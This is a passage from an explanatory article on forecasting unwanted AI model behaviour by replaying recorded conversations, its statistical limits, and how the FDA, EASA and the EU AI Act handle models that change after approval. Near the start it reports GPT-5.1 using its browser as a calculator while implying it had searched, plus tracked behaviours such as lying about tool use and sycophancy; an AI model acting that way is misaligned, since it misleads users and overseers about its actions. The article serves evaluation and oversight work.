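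An earlier version of this work, *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), reports that after release, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving users the impression that it had searched for the answer. OpenAI traced this to a training error that rewarded browser use. Replaying conversations before release could have revealed the behaviour, since ordinary requests triggered it.

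In the later, much larger study, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. It used only conversations from people who had allowed their data to be used to improve its models, and it removed identifying information first. OpenAI compared its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates it measured after release and judged the forecasts informative, particularly for behaviours whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

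Predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is a more modest achievement than predicting its exact rate. Suppose an unwanted behaviour appears in 1 in 10,000 responses from the old model and 2 in 10,000 from the new one. A forecast of 4 in 10,000 for the new model gets the direction of the change right but the rate wrong by a factor of two. Rarer behaviours are harder to forecast. If one occurs in 1 in 100,000 responses, a replay of 100,000 conversations has a 37% chance of missing it.

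The method replays recorded data without reordering it. It also stops after one new response, so it cannot show how the user would have replied. A slightly sycophantic answer might look harmless in the replay, yet encourage a real user to ask for more of the same over the next ten messages. Larson and colleagues similarly ran recorded stick movements through the F-15 simulator. The simulated aircraft closely matched the real one, but the pilot's inputs were fixed.

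Conversations with an old model may also stop being typical once the new one attracts different users. Replaying them might not have prevented the GPT-4o failure, because someone would still have had to choose to measure sycophancy or notice it as a new behaviour.

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether WildChat, a public collection, could be used instead. WildChat's users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI took a representative sample and had newer models write the final response. If this method forecasts well, a behaviour that appears in 0.1% of the new responses should also appear in about 0.1% of the models' responses in actual use. People who used a free service for older models may ask different questions from today's customers, so agreement for one model would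 not guarantee agreement for the next.

### What regulators accept

In 2006 Jacklin noted that US aviation rules did not yet address adaptive systems. Regulators have since found ways to approve models that change, mostly by requiring developers to describe the changes in advance.

#### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. The plan must describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, issued in December 2024, covers both automatic and manual updates.

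A company might plan to retrain a model on images from new scanners. It would state where the images will come from, how accurate each new version must be and what happens if a version fails. The FDA mainly asks for recorded data from real patients, separate from the training data. Monitoring after release adds evidence from anomaly detection. The FDA's guidance does not require the company to train on the same data in many random orders, although doing so would show how much a planned update depends on the order in which patients arrive.

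Repeated updates also make it more likely that a faulty version will pass testing. Suppose a test wrongly accepts a harmful update 5% of the time. If retraining produces 20 harmful updates over several years, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Larger test sets or stricter thresholds can reduce this risk.

#### Aviation in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more restrictive. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) covers models that finish learning before approval and then stay fixed. It leaves models that keep learning in operation for later work, so a controller like the one on the F-15 could not be approved under it. In November 2025, the agency published a proposal that began to turn its guidance into formal rules.

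For fixed models, EASA asks for evidence related to all three strategies. Developers must analyse how stable the learning algorithm is when the training data change, which has a similar purpose to a sequence study. They must also test the model across its intended operating conditions, and simulation can supply some of those tests. The system itself must monitor whether its inputs stay within those conditions, which requires a detector.

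#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems to continue learning after release. Under Article 43, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification and so need no new assessment. This resembles the FDA's approach. Other changes may require a new assessment if they affect compliance or the system's intended purpose.

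Article 15 of the Act requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence a system's future inputs. For example, a system that ranks job applicants might learn from the people a company hires. If it ranks one group too low, the company hires fewer people from that group, and the next round of training contains fewer examples of their success. Shuffling the old records cannot reveal this effect, but a simulation in which each ranking affects the next set of records could. The Act does not prescribe such a simulation, but it requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release.

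These duties do not apply yet because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Civil aviation is largely exempt from the Act's direct requirements, but the EU will take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.
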